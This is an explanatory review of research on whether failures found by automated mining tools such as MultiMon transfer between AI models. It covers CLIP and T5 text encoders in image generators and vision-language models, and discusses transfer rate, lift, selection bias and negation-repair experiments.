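# Do automatically mined AI failures transfer to other models and other kinds of system?

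## What it means for a mined failure to transfer

Automated failure mining uses software to find inputs that an AI model gets wrong. Testers have traditionally written examples by hand to check for weaknesses they already suspected, so they found only those weaknesses. A mining tool searches a large space of inputs, keeps the ones the model gets wrong, and usually sorts them into groups with a plain-language description such as "ignores negation". Each input it keeps is a mined failure, each description is a failure category, and the model being searched is the source model. A mined failure transfers if a different system, the target model, also gets it wrong. Developers can apply the results of one search to many models if most failures transfer, but need to search each model separately if few do.

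*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, one of the best-known tools for mining failures. MultiMon first compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. It keeps the pairs that have nearly the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents a sentence inside the model) in the model under test but are far apart in meaning according to a separate reference model. "A table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" are such a pair, and at least one of the two must come out wrong. A language model, GPT-4 in the main runs, then reads 150 of these pairs and describes the patterns in them. Finally, GPT-4 writes new pairs from each description, and the tool checks whether they fail too. GPT-4 could in principle have repeated weaknesses described in its training data, so the researchers also asked it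 for categories without showing it any pairs, and it produced only 2 of the 14 that the full procedure found.

Newer tools use the results of earlier tests to guide their search for failures. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a text and answer in text. A questioner model writes questions about a photograph, the VLM under test answers them, and a third model checks that each question was fair and marks the answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards the questioner when the VLM answers wrongly, with a bonus for variety so that it doesn't keep asking the same kind of question, such as "how many". *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adapts fuzz testing, the software practice of feeding a program many varied inputs to see what breaks it. It flips or recolours the picture,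 paraphrases or negates the question, and trains the question writer on whatever caused errors.

However, an answer that looks wrong is only a candidate failure, because a tool that edits a photograph and rewords the question may also change the correct answer. A model that answers the new question correctly would then be marked wrong against the old answer key. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) therefore uses a judge model that decides, before seeing the tested model's output, whether the old answer still holds, and only then marks the output. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the candidates. If a question with a faulty answer key stayed in the set, every model that answered it correctly would be marked wrong, and the faulty key would look like a failure that transfers across all of them.

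### Where the shared parts sit

Most systems that generate images, video and 3D scenes have two stages. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding. A generator, typically a diffusion model that starts from noise and removes it step by step, then uses that embedding, rather than the words themselves, to produce the output. Many systems took their text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions to give a matching image and caption similar embeddings. Others, such as the image generator DeepFloyd, use the encoder of T5, a language model trained on text alone. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 uses a proprietary encoder.

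If CLIP gives "a few cups" and "many cups" almost the same embedding, every generator that relies on CLIP starts from almost the same numbers for both prompts. A generator could still pick up the small difference, or a second encoder in the same system could distinguish the prompts, so one has to run the generator to find out whether the failure transfers. Tong and colleagues ran the generators, and most of the failures they mined in CLIP's text encoder reappeared in the images.

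In a VLM, a vision encoder turns the image into numbers, and a language model reads those numbers together with the user's question and writes the answer. Some older designs fuse image and text in a single network, but Duan and colleagues describe recent open-weight families as pairing a vision encoder with a language model. The vision encoder is therefore the part that two VLMs are most likely to share, and CLIP's is again a frequent choice.

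There is reason to expect failures to transfer between systems that share a component, but the failures may originate elsewhere. Xu and colleagues attribute some VLM errors to the language model's bias towards text and to poor alignment between the encoder and the language model. An error with either cause may well disappear in a VLM that has the same encoder but a different language model. Systems with no common parts may also make similar errors, for instance because they learned from similar data.

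### Input, category and search procedure

Researchers use the word "transfer" for at least three different findings.

In one sense of transfer, the same input fails again on another model. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) mined questions about meeting transcripts that AI meeting assistants answered badly, then put each question, unchanged, to other models. Only the model differs between runs, so this kind of transfer is the easiest to interpret.

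A failure category can also recur in another model, with different inputs causing the failures. Jain and colleagues ran their search separately against three VLMs from the Qwen family and compared failure rates for each skill. Sign recognition stayed hard, with failure rates of 57.5%, 49.2% and 49.9% for the models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, the last of which is from a newer generation. For detecting fine-grained differences, the rates were 58.2%, 44.4% and 12.2%. Both skills counted as weaknesses of the smallest model, but only sign recognition was still a serious weakness in the largest. Each model faced questions from a questioner trained against that model, so these figures don't measure whether any particular question fails on all three.

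Lastly, the search procedure may work on more than one model. The same procedure, run from scratch on each of the three Qwen models, produced failures on 47.6%, 44.6% and 29.4% of valid questions. This is useful to a tester who wants a method for the next model, but it doesn't show that any two of the models share a failure.

An input can transfer without its category, or the reverse. A target may fail on the "few cups" prompt because it draws tables badly, which is a failure on the same input but not of the same category. Or it may draw the cups correctly and still confuse few and many when the prompt is about birds. Xu and colleagues use a design that falls between testing inputs and testing categories. They train a question writer against one VLM, freeze it, and put its new questions to several others. All the VLMs get identical questions, but the questions were not selected individually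 because the source had failed on them. If anything transfers, it is what the question writer learned about hard questions in general.

### Transfer rate, base failure rate and lift

For inputs, three quantities do most of the work:

- **transfer rate** = mined failures that the target also gets wrong ÷ mined failures tried on the target
- **base failure rate** = comparable unmined inputs that the target gets wrong ÷ comparable unmined inputs tried on it
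- **lift** = transfer rate ÷ base failure rate

A lift of 1 means that inputs mined on the source make the target fail no more often than comparable inputs do. Lift cannot exceed 2 on a target that fails on half of all comparable inputs, but it can reach 20 on one that fails on 5%, so lifts on weak and strong targets are hard to compare directly.

The unmined inputs used for comparison should resemble the mined ones in everything except the mining. Tong and colleagues achieved this by feeding random pairs of sentences into the same pipeline, so that the same language model wrote both sets of prompts in the same style. Comparing the failure rate on mined inputs with the target's score on a standard benchmark can be very misleading. In the experiments of Jain and colleagues, the smallest Qwen model wrongly answered 32.2% of the valid questions from an untrained questioner and 47.6% of those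 from the trained one. Measuring the second figure against a benchmark error rate of, say, 10% would credit the search with a gain that came mostly from the style of the questions.

The source model also has a **repeat rate**, the share of mined failures that it gets wrong again on a fresh run. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), every configuration showed some failures over repeated runs with fixed prompts and settings, though most of the outputs were fine. The benchmark in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was built by rejecting every question that leading models answered correctly, yet models score above zero on it, partly because of this randomness.

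If the target were an exact copy of the source, its transfer rate would equal the repeat rate. So a transfer rate of 60% is close to a perfect result when the repeat rate is 65%, but well short of one when it is 100%. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, checked whether chance could explain the failures they mined. Their tool rewords a maths problem up to fifteen times and stops at the first rewording that the model gets wrong. With that many attempts, a model that slipped at random on one rewording in twenty would fail on more than half of the problems. They therefore added a controlled experiment to separate failures caused by the rewording from failures that come from sampling the model many times.

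### Selection

Mined failures also overstate how weak the source is compared with any other model, because they are selected from inputs on which the source did badly. Repeated runs do not remove this distortion. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that test sets built against one model tend to lower every model's score, but lower that model's score disproportionately.

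Including a model's own mined failures in a comparison can change how it ranks against other models. Khairy and colleagues pooled 1,047 questions mined from three OpenAI models (GPT-5.2-chat, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini) and ran other models on the pool. GPT-4.1 failed on 58.5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V3.2, which had contributed none, failed on 48.2%. But a third of the pool consists of GPT-4.1's own failures, and on the rest GPT-4.1 did better than DeepSeek-V3.2. It failed on 51% of the questions from GPT-5.2-chat, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and on 33% of those from GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 44%.

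### A worked example

In this invented example, a search on model A yields 200 mined questions. On a second run, A gets 160 of them wrong, a repeat rate of 80%. Model B, the target, gets 90 of them wrong, a transfer rate of 45%.

Whether B's 90 errors on the 200 mined questions are evidence of transfer depends on how often B gets unmined questions of the same kind wrong, so its 45% error rate alone doesn't show that it has nearly half of A's weaknesses. If B gets 30% of the unmined questions wrong, the lift is 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5, and the search on A did pick out questions that are unusually hard for B. If B gets 45% of them wrong, the lift is 1, and we would expect B to make just as many errors on 200 questions drawn at random.

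A's 160 errors against B's 90 also do not show that A is the weaker model, because A's mistakes determined which questions went into the set. Comparing the two models would require unmined questions, or a second set mined on B. With 200 questions, chance moves a rate of 45% by about seven points either way, so if the base failure rate were 40%, the result would not show whether anything had transferred.

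### Why direction matters

Mined failures often appear to transfer much better from a strong model to a weak one than the other way. Khairy and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini failed on 54% of the questions mined from GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of their three models, while GPT-5.2-chat failed on only 17% of those mined from GPT-4.1-mini. They explain that a strong model fails on subtle, difficult questions that weaker models also get wrong, while a weak model also fails on easy questions that the strong one answers correctly.

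If a strong and a weak model answer the same large set of questions, the number that both get wrong is the same whichever model we start from. The transfer rate from strong to weak is that number divided by the number of questions the strong model gets wrong. The rate from weak to strong divides it by the number the weak model gets wrong, which is larger. The two rates therefore differ in proportion to how often the models fail overall. Lift corrects for this difference, so it is equal in both directions, provided that the mined failures are a fair sample of each model's failures.

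The published figures allow a rough estimate of lift, the transfer rate divided by the target model's base failure rate. The search found failures on 5.2% of questions for GPT-5.2-chat and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. If these roughly match the base failure rates, the 54% transfer rate from GPT-5.2-chat to GPT-4.1-mini is a lift of about 3.5 and the 17% rate in the other direction is a lift of about 3.3, so most of the gap disappears. The gap shrinks less for GPT-5.2-chat and GPT-4.1, where transfer rates of 51% and 20% become lifts of about 5.0 and 3.8. The true lifts are probably higher, because searches aimed at each model find more failures than ordinary questions would. The transfer table also doesn't show how often a model fails the same question again, so some of the 46% of GPT-5.2-chat's failures that did not transfer to GPT-4.1-mini may be questions that GPT-5.2-chat would itself answer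 correctly on a second run.

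## Failures mined in CLIP's text encoder and tested in image generators

Much of the evidence that mined failures transfer goes back to MultiMon, which Tong and colleagues first published as a preprint in June 2023. They searched for failures in CLIP's text encoder without generating any images, then checked whether image generators that use CLIP drew the wrong thing. This tests transfer from one component to whole systems that contain it. Tong and colleagues say only that these systems likely use CLIP, presumably because one of them, Midjourney, is a closed commercial product.

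### The 14 categories

The sentence pairs came from two public datasets: MS-COCO's photograph captions, and SNLI, which is used to test whether one sentence follows from another. Tong and colleagues found 33,922 pairs in SNLI and more than two million in MS-COCO that CLIP embedded similarly but DistilRoBERTa, the text-only reference model, did not. GPT-4 derived its 14 failure categories from the 150 most extreme pairs.

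To measure how reliably a category produces failures, they had GPT-4 write 82 new pairs from the category's description and counted a pair as a success if its cosine similarity in CLIP was above 0.88. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.) This test covers only CLIP's embeddings, not what an image generator would draw.

| Category | Typical contrast | Pairs above 0.88 |
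|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | a bowl with many apples / few apples | 98.7% |
| Temporal differences | a child opening a present / about to open it | 96.2% |
| Swapped roles | a girl pushing a boy / a boy pushing a girl | 91.5% |
| Absence and presence | a sky with clouds / without clouds | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | a cat on top of a car / underneath it | 89.6% |
| Numerical differences | two children playing soccer / four children | 72.0% |
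| Intensity | light rain / a heavy downpour | 62.5% |
| Action or state | a car driving / a parked car | 41.5% |

The success rate was 100% for negation and 1.2% for homonyms (words with two meanings). Tong and colleagues write that 12 of the 14 categories succeed at least half the time, but only 11 do in their figures for GPT-4.

These rates depend heavily on which model writes the pairs. Given the same description of the quantifier problem, GPT-4 wrote successful pairs 98.7% of the time, Claude 65.8%, and GPT-3.5 never. A low rate may therefore mean that the model writing the pairs was bad at it, not that CLIP handles the category well.

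A high success rate can also mislead. Tong and colleagues used DistilRoBERTa to filter the sentences they collected, but did not apply a similar filter to the new pairs. If CLIP embedded "a nice house" and "a lovely house" alike, the pair would count as a success, although the two phrases should have similar embeddings. This matters most for the near-synonym category, which scored 65.9%, and is a good reason to look at actual images.

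### The labelled test

For the downstream test, Tong and colleagues took 100 sentence pairs from MultiMon and 100 from the baseline, which started the same pipeline from random pairs of MS-COCO captions instead of mined ones. For each pair, they randomly picked one of four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 or XL, or Midjourney 5.1) and generated an image for each sentence, for 400 images in total.

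Two authors labelled every image without knowing which pipeline it came from. The annotator saw one image with both sentences and decided whether the image matched sentence 1, sentence 2 or neither. A pair counted as a failure if at least one of its images was labelled with the wrong sentence or "neither".

MultiMon's pairs failed 80.0% of the time, about 3.9 times the baseline pairs' rate of 20.5%. Tong and colleagues pooled two annotators' labels on 100 pairs, so 20.5% would be 41 failures out of 200 judgements. They don't report how often the annotators agreed. Since both judged the same images, the evidence is closer to 100 independent judgements than to 200. Chance could move each rate by about eight points either way, which is small beside the gap of almost 60 points.

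The 80% is only an approximate transfer rate, because Tong and colleagues tested GPT-4's pairs without first discarding those that CLIP could distinguish. Averaged over the 14 categories, about 71% of GPT-4's pairs had a CLIP similarity above 0.88, MultiMon's threshold for a failure. If the 100 test pairs were typical, CLIP distinguished close to 30 of them reasonably well by that standard. The generators probably failed less often on those, so the rate for true CLIP failures may be somewhat higher than 80%.

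### From pairs to single images

Most other studies report how often a single output is wrong, so comparing a failure rate for pairs with theirs requires a conversion. A pair fails if at least one of its images is wrong. If 80% of pairs fail, 40% of images are wrong when each failed pair has exactly one wrong image, and 80% are wrong when each has two. If errors on the two images are independent, the share of wrong images *p* satisfies 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 0.80, so *p* ≈ 55%.

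| Assumption | MultiMon images wrong | Baseline images wrong | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong image per failed pair | 40% | 10% | 3.9 |
| Independent errors | 55% | 11% | 5.1 |
| Two wrong images per failed pair | 80% | 20.5% | 3.9 |

The number of errors per failed pair may differ between the two sets. In the least favourable case, with one error per failed pair in MultiMon's set and two in the baseline, the lift is still about 2.

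The reasoning behind MultiMon suggests an error rate near the bottom of the range for its own pairs. If the generator draws much the same table for "a few cups" and "many cups", that table will match one of the two prompts, so each failed pair would contain one wrong image and one right one. It is therefore safer to read the result as image generators getting 40% to 55% of these prompts wrong, rather than 80%.

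### Wrong images and ambiguous ones

The annotators guessed which sentence had produced an image; they did not judge whether the image was correct. For the pair "a curious cat" and "a scared cat", which is on MultiMon's list, a generator might draw two wide-eyed cats that each fit both sentences. An annotator who has to choose would pick the wrong sentence about half the time, and would have a 75% chance of making at least one mistake across the two images. The pair would then usually count as a failure, even though neither image contradicts its prompt.

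The 80% is thus close to what we would expect if the images carried no information about which prompt they came from. This could be because CLIP lost the distinction between the prompts, or because the prompts overlap a good deal in the images they allow.

Tong and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking annotators whether the two sentences would produce visually identical images. The annotators said yes for about 9% of MultiMon's prompts. It is unclear whether these pairs also counted as failures. If all of them did, the failure rate on the remaining pairs is 71 out of 91, or 78%. If none did, it is 80 out of 91, or 88%. Either way, the pairs that annotators recognised as equivalent barely affect the headline rate. The published totals don't show how many of the remaining pairs have sentences that differ in meaning but can share a picture.

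### What the baseline controls for

The baseline shows that image generators don't fail on most prompts GPT-4 writes, so GPT-4's authorship alone doesn't explain the failures. It is less clear that the baseline isolates CLIP's part in them.

One of the baseline pairs was "a woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "a beautiful landscape painting on a wall". The two images would differ in almost everything, so an annotator could match them to the right sentences even if the generator got several details wrong. MultiMon's pairs usually differ in one detail, and a generator that misses it fails the pair. Some of the gap between 80% and 20.5% must come from this difference in difficulty, which would exist with any text encoder.

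A stricter baseline would use pairs that differ in one detail but that CLIP embeds well apart. Tong and colleagues already had some of these, since a fair number of GPT-4's pairs had a CLIP similarity below 0.88. They plotted failures against CLIP similarity and found that the failure rate rises with it, as we'd expect if CLIP is responsible. But they don't say whether the plot includes the baseline pairs. If it does, the easy baseline pairs at the low end could account for part of the rise.

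Many of the failures they display also have an unusual subject, such as a woman proposing to a man, a plane flying below the sky, or a table not set for dinner. A generator trained on thousands of images of men proposing may draw a man proposing regardless of what the text encoder passes on. Changing only the generator's text encoder can separate these explanations, and later researchers ran that test for negation.

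### No rate for any one generator

The paper gives one failure rate for all four generators together, with no breakdown by generator or by category, so we can't tell whether, for example, Midjourney did better than Stable Diffusion 1.5. A breakdown by generator would have been imprecise anyway, because random assignment gives each generator about 25 MultiMon pairs, and a rate of 80% on 25 pairs is uncertain by about 16 points either way.

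Tong and colleagues also ran each pair on only one generator, so the labelled test can't show that the same pair fails on several. They nevertheless conclude that the same inputs produce failures across all the systems they tried. They support this with examples, such as "a shelf with few books" and "a cat lying outside a box", that each went wrong on Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Midjourney 5.1 and DALL-E. They chose the examples by running both prompts in a pair and selecting an incorrect output, which shows that shared failures exist but not how common they are. DALL-E appears only in these examples, not in the labelled test, although the paper's introduction lists it with the other systems just before giving the 80% figure.

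The code page for *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Models with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt) includes the labelling script and a file of answers, so others can repeat the labelling.

### How the 0.88 threshold came about

The threshold that defines success for the 14 categories comes from these same labels. Tong and colleagues grouped the labelled pairs by CLIP similarity and plotted the share of failures in each group. The share rose fairly steadily with similarity and jumped at 0.88, where 65% of pairs were failures. They took 0.88 as the cut-off above which a generator is likely to get a pair wrong.

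A 100% success rate for negation therefore means that every negation pair passed a threshold at which roughly a third of pairs still produced correct images. For a category with a 90% success rate, the predicted failure rate in a generator is at least 0.90 × 0.65, or about 59%. The real figure should be higher, since many pairs lie well above the threshold.

The main text describes the 65% as a share of pairs, but the appendix describes it as a share of the individual examples in those pairs. If it is a share of single images, the share of failed pairs at 0.88 must be at least 65% and could be much higher.

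The position of the jump is also uncertain. Two hundred pairs spread over several similarity bands leave few in each band, so a jump between neighbouring bands can easily be noise. Tong and colleagues did not check the threshold on a second set of labelled pairs, and they note that it depends on the model. The threshold doesn't affect the comparison of 80% with 20.5%, but moving it to 0.92 or 0.85 would change most of the success rates in the table above.

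### Why a small difference may be enough

As Tong and colleagues concede, a generator could in principle still use the small difference between two embeddings. How much room does this leave?

Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.88 still differ considerably. If both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is *c*, the distance between them is √(2(1 − *c*)). At 0.88 that is 0.49, about half the length of either embedding. CLIP also tends to give different prompts similar embeddings. In *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023), a study of images made with Stable Diffusion, similarities between prompts ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. Stable Diffusion still draws different pictures for different prompts, so it must be able to use differences of this size at least some of the time.

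Some of the caption pairs that CLIP confuses have similarities well above 0.88. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that, for one size of CLIP, the average similarity between a caption and its edited version was 0.992 when the edit flipped a relation and 0.943 when it flipped a colour. These correspond to distances of about 0.13 and 0.34. MultiMon likewise had a far higher success rate with spatial relations (89.6%) than with differences in attributes such as colour and size (35.3%).

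A generator also receives more information from CLIP than MultiMon measured. CLIP's usual sentence embedding is a single vector, taken from the token that marks the end of the text, as *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) explains. Stable Diffusion receives one vector for every token in the prompt. According to *TIE* (2026), CLIP computes each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it. In "a bowl with few apples", the vector at "few" therefore reflects that word quite directly, even if the end-of-text vector retains little of it. The generator could use the vector at "few" to draw fewer apples.

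This argument works better for some categories than for others. Swapping "few" for "many" changes a word in the prompt, and the generator can respond to that word. Swapping the roles in "a girl pushing a boy" changes only the word order, so the generator has to infer who pushes whom from whatever information about order the vectors contain. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) tested generators on reordered sentences. It found that text encoders tended to place a sentence closer to a reordering that changed its meaning than to a paraphrase that kept it, apparently because the reordering shares more of its wording.

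Researchers disagree about whether the order information is missing altogether. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that CLIP's text embeddings preserve which attribute goes with which object, but that this information is lost when CLIP matches text to images. The study does not cover negation or spatial relations. If the paper is right, a generator could in theory learn to extract some of the information that MultiMon would treat as lost.

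Most of the mined failures still seem to have transferred, which suggests that the generators of 2023 made little use of these small differences, perhaps because little in their training rewarded using them.

### Later tests: replacing the text encoder

Later researchers have tested some of MultiMon's categories with new prompts instead of the original pairs. The most useful of these studies are on negation, because they change the text encoder but keep the same generator.

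Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, first confirmed the weakness in CLIP itself. They asked CLIP to match photographs of faces to descriptions such as "a person wearing glasses" or "a person not wearing glasses". It chose correctly 60.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They suspected the training data. In LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images that developers often use to train public versions of CLIP, only 0.70% of captions contain a word such as "no" or "without", and in many of those the word has nothing to do with the picture ("You will NOT fail with this technique").

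They then trained CLIP's text encoder further on 229,000 image-caption pairs, many with accurate negations, while keeping the vision encoder frozen. Freezing the vision encoder keeps the new text embeddings in roughly the same space as the old ones, so an existing generator can use the new text encoder without retraining. They put the new encoder into two versions of Stable Diffusion and compared them with the originals on 107 prompts, such as "a dog not running", with five images for each. They used a separate model to check whether each image showed the subject and left out the negated thing.

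Cai, Thomason and Rostami (2025), in *TNG-CLIP*, ran a similar experiment with their own negation-trained encoder and 2,000 prompts. GPT-4o wrote the prompts by rewriting MS-COCO captions so that one object was absent, and it also judged the images.

| Study | Generator | Correct with original encoder | Correct with negation-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 29.5% | 44.9% |
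| Park and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | 30.8% | 42.1% |
| Cai and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.6% | 45.7% |

With their original encoders, these generators got about 70% of negated prompts wrong. This per-image rate is higher than the 40% to 55% estimated from MultiMon's pairs, but the two aren't directly comparable. In a pair such as "a sky with clouds" and "a sky without clouds", only one prompt contains the negation, and the other should be easy. If the easy prompt nearly always comes out right, a 70% failure rate on negated prompts means that about 70% of pairs and 35% of images fail. The three studies are therefore broadly consistent, even though they used different prompts and judges.

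Neither study tested comparable prompts without negation under the same scoring, so neither gives a lift. Their most useful result comes from changing the text encoder while keeping the rest of the generator the same. The gain of 11 to 15 points must therefore come from the encoder. This shows that CLIP's handling of negation is one cause of the errors in the images, which MultiMon's test could only suggest.

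Changing the text encoder can make the images better or worse. Both studies also tried CoN-CLIP, an earlier attempt to teach CLIP negation, and the share of correct images fell from 29.5% to 24.3% in Park and colleagues' test and from 32.6% to 28.4% in Cai and colleagues' test. Cai and colleagues split the score into two parts and found that with CoN-CLIP the generator left out the unwanted object more often but also left out more of the wanted ones. Their own encoder had some of the same drawback but scored much higher overall.

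The gains are still modest. The new encoders removed between 16% and 22% of the failures, and most negated prompts still produced wrong images. The repair may be incomplete. On a test in which a model must choose between two images for a negated description, the encoder of Park and colleagues scored 63%, compared with 57% for the original CLIP and 50% for guessing. The generators may also be unable to use the new information well, because they were trained only with the old encoder. Or they may have a strong tendency to draw whatever objects a prompt mentions, which no text encoder could fully correct. The experiments don't separate these explanations, so the share of failures they removed is only a minimum for the share that CLIP causes.

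These results also qualify a prediction by Tong and colleagues, who wrote that repairing CLIP's embeddings would not be enough because most systems built on CLIP would need retraining on the new ones. An encoder that stays close to the old embeddings fixes at least part of the problem without retraining those systems. However, on a benchmark of ordinary prompts, Stable Diffusion XL's score fell from 0.849 to 0.802 with the new encoder, while Stable Diffusion 1.4's stayed about the same. Park and colleagues suggest that adapting the generator to the encoder might recover the loss, which is a weaker form of what Tong and colleagues predicted.

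There is less evidence on the other categories, although several of them clearly persist in generators newer than those in the 2023 test. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025) survey negation, counting and spatial relations as persistent failures of text-to-image models, all three of which are MultiMon categories. They attribute less of the problem to the text encoder and point to the near absence of explicit negation in training data, to the way attention (the mechanism these models use to relate words to parts of an image) handles strict logic, and to evaluation metrics that reward plausible pictures over accurate ones. Researchers are still working on repairs, and *Negation without Confusion* (2026) tests a new method for negation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1.

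If causes like these matter as much as Vatsa and colleagues believe, generators without CLIP should fail on many of the same prompts. Tong and colleagues found signs of this in a small trial on two such systems.

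## Image generators that use a different text encoder

Tong and colleagues tested whether the failures that MultiMon mined in CLIP's text encoder also occur in two image generators: DeepFloyd, which uses T5's encoder, and DALL-E 3, whose encoder OpenAI has not disclosed. DeepFloyd failed on 70.8% of the prompts and DALL-E 3 on 69.3%, which suggests that CLIP's encoder is not the only cause of the failures. Tong and colleagues took this as encouraging evidence of transfer, and suggested that the training data of different encoders may have similar gaps.

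### The test on 27 prompts

The 27 prompts came from the figures in the first version of the MultiMon paper, from June 2023. Each was a single sentence, such as "a shelf with few books", and the researchers judged the images by hand. OpenAI had not yet released DALL-E 3, so the model's failures can't have influenced the choice of prompts.

Every prompt on the list was chosen because some generator had failed on it. CLIP may have caused some of those failures. Others may come from an unusual subject, such as a woman proposing to a man, which would probably be as hard for DeepFloyd as for Stable Diffusion.

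A baseline would have helped to separate the two, but Tong and colleagues didn't test DeepFloyd or DALL-E 3 on comparison prompts. If DeepFloyd fails on 20% of comparable unmined prompts, its 70.8% failure rate on the mined ones is a lift of 3.5. If it fails on 50% of them, because they are equally odd, the lift is 1.4. Tong and colleagues also don't report how often a generator that uses CLIP fails again when it is rerun on the same prompts, so we can't tell whether 70.8% is lower than that.

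The published failure rates, 70.8% and 69.3%, are also hard to reconcile with 27 prompts. Nineteen failures out of 27 would give 70.4% and 18 would give 66.7%. Two, three or four judgements per prompt don't produce the published figures either. Dropping three prompts could explain 70.8% (17 of 24), but no fraction of 27 or fewer prompts gives 69.3%. Tong and colleagues may have averaged over more images than they describe. With 27 prompts, chance could move each figure by about 17 points either way, so the gap between the two systems isn't evidence that one fails more often than the other.

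These figures can't be compared directly with the 80% that Tong and colleagues found for generators likely to use CLIP, so the similarity doesn't show that most of the failures survive a change of encoder. The 80% is a rate for pairs, which corresponds to roughly 40% to 55% of single images. Per image, DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3 did worse on CLIP's failures than the generators in which CLIP was the suspected cause. The most likely explanation is selection, since nobody had screened the pairs behind the 80% by looking at images first.

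The list is also too short to show which categories transfer. Roughly sorted, six prompts are about number or quantity, six about an action or its timing, five about something absent, four about who does what to whom, three about position and three about size. A few are hard to judge from one picture. "A man closing a book" looks much like a man opening one, and "a slightly tall building" could describe most buildings.

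The test shows that some prompts CLIP confuses also fail in a generator built on T5, but it doesn't measure how much more often they fail than other difficult prompts.

### Mining T5 directly

Tong and colleagues also ran MultiMon from scratch with T5 in place of CLIP. GPT-4 described eight categories of failure, and the new pairs it wrote from them succeeded 77.3% of the time on average, compared with about 71% for CLIP's 14 categories.

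This seems to make T5 slightly worse than CLIP, but the two averages probably don't measure the same thing. The 0.88 threshold for success came from images by generators likely to use CLIP, and Tong and colleagues give no separate threshold for T5. T5's encoder also produces a sequence of vectors, one for each token (*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, 2026). Computing one similarity score for two sentences requires merging each sequence into a single vector, and the merged vectors can be similar even when the sequences that reach the generator differ.

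The T5 categories partly overlap with CLIP's:

| T5 category | Typical contrast | Closest CLIP category |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal differences | sunrise / midnight | Same name, different meaning |
| Negation and antonyms | likes cats / doesn't like cats | Negation |
| Homonyms | orange the colour / orange the fruit | Homonyms |
| Comparatives and superlatives | unclear (see below) | Spatial relations |
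| Real and hypothetical | I have a horse / If I had a horse | None |
| Implicit and explicit contexts | no bird in the sky / a sky full of birds | Absence and presence |
| Pronouns | he / they | Numerical differences, loosely |
| Semantic roles | a knight fights a dragon / a dragon fights a knight | Swapped roles |

Tong and colleagues describe two of these, pronouns and temporal differences, as unique to T5. But "temporal differences" is also on CLIP's list, where it refers to whether an event is happening, has happened or is about to happen. For T5 it refers to the time of day. Someone comparing only the labels would wrongly count this as a failure that CLIP and T5 share.

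The printed description of the comparatives category is about a car following a truck closely or at a safe distance. It repeats the text for a spatial category that MultiMon found in CLIP when searching for failures relevant to self-driving cars. This is presumably a copying error, so we can't tell what T5 got wrong. Even a real match between the CLIP and T5 lists may be weak evidence of transfer. Homonyms appear on both lists, but GPT-4's homonym pairs almost never passed the threshold for CLIP.

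A category that appears on only one list is also weak evidence, because the lists change with the language model and the sentences used. For CLIP, GPT-4 found 14 categories, Claude 11 and GPT-3.5 eight. Temporal differences appeared only with sentences from MS-COCO, and numerical differences only with sentences from SNLI. T5's list has no category for quantifiers, but a run on other sentences might well have produced one.

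The images are better evidence that some failures are specific to one system. Tong and colleagues show prompts from the T5 search that failed on DeepFloyd but worked on Stable Diffusion XL. Other prompts that failed on DeepFloyd include "they are changing tires" and "a playground full of kids in the evening". As with the 27 prompts, they chose the examples and didn't count how many others behaved the same way. DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion XL also differ in much more than their encoders, so the examples don't show that T5 is responsible.

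### Comparing encoders in matched generators

Training the same generator twice, with a different encoder each time, isolates the encoder's effect much better. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced Google's generator Imagen, reports such a test. The researchers trained two billion-parameter diffusion models, one on embeddings from T5-XXL (the largest T5) and one on embeddings from CLIP. Human raters then compared their images for DrawBench, a set of prompts in 11 categories, including counting. In all 11, the raters thought the T5 images matched the prompts better.

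This is good evidence that T5 was the better encoder for prompt-following. However, raters were choosing between two images, so they could prefer T5's in a category where both generators usually fail, and so the result is compatible with DeepFloyd's 70.8%.

Studies of the embeddings suggest where the advantage comes from. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) measured how often a prompt can be recovered exactly from its embedding. Standard CLIP scored lower than a version whose text encoder had first trained on ordinary text, by 15.7 points on prompts without negations or multiples and by 29 points on prompts with negations. Making CLIP larger raised recovery by 20.7 points on prompts without spatial relations, but by only 4 points on prompts with them. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024)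 similarly found that CLIP's embeddings are a poor source of information about where objects should go, and that T5's are better.

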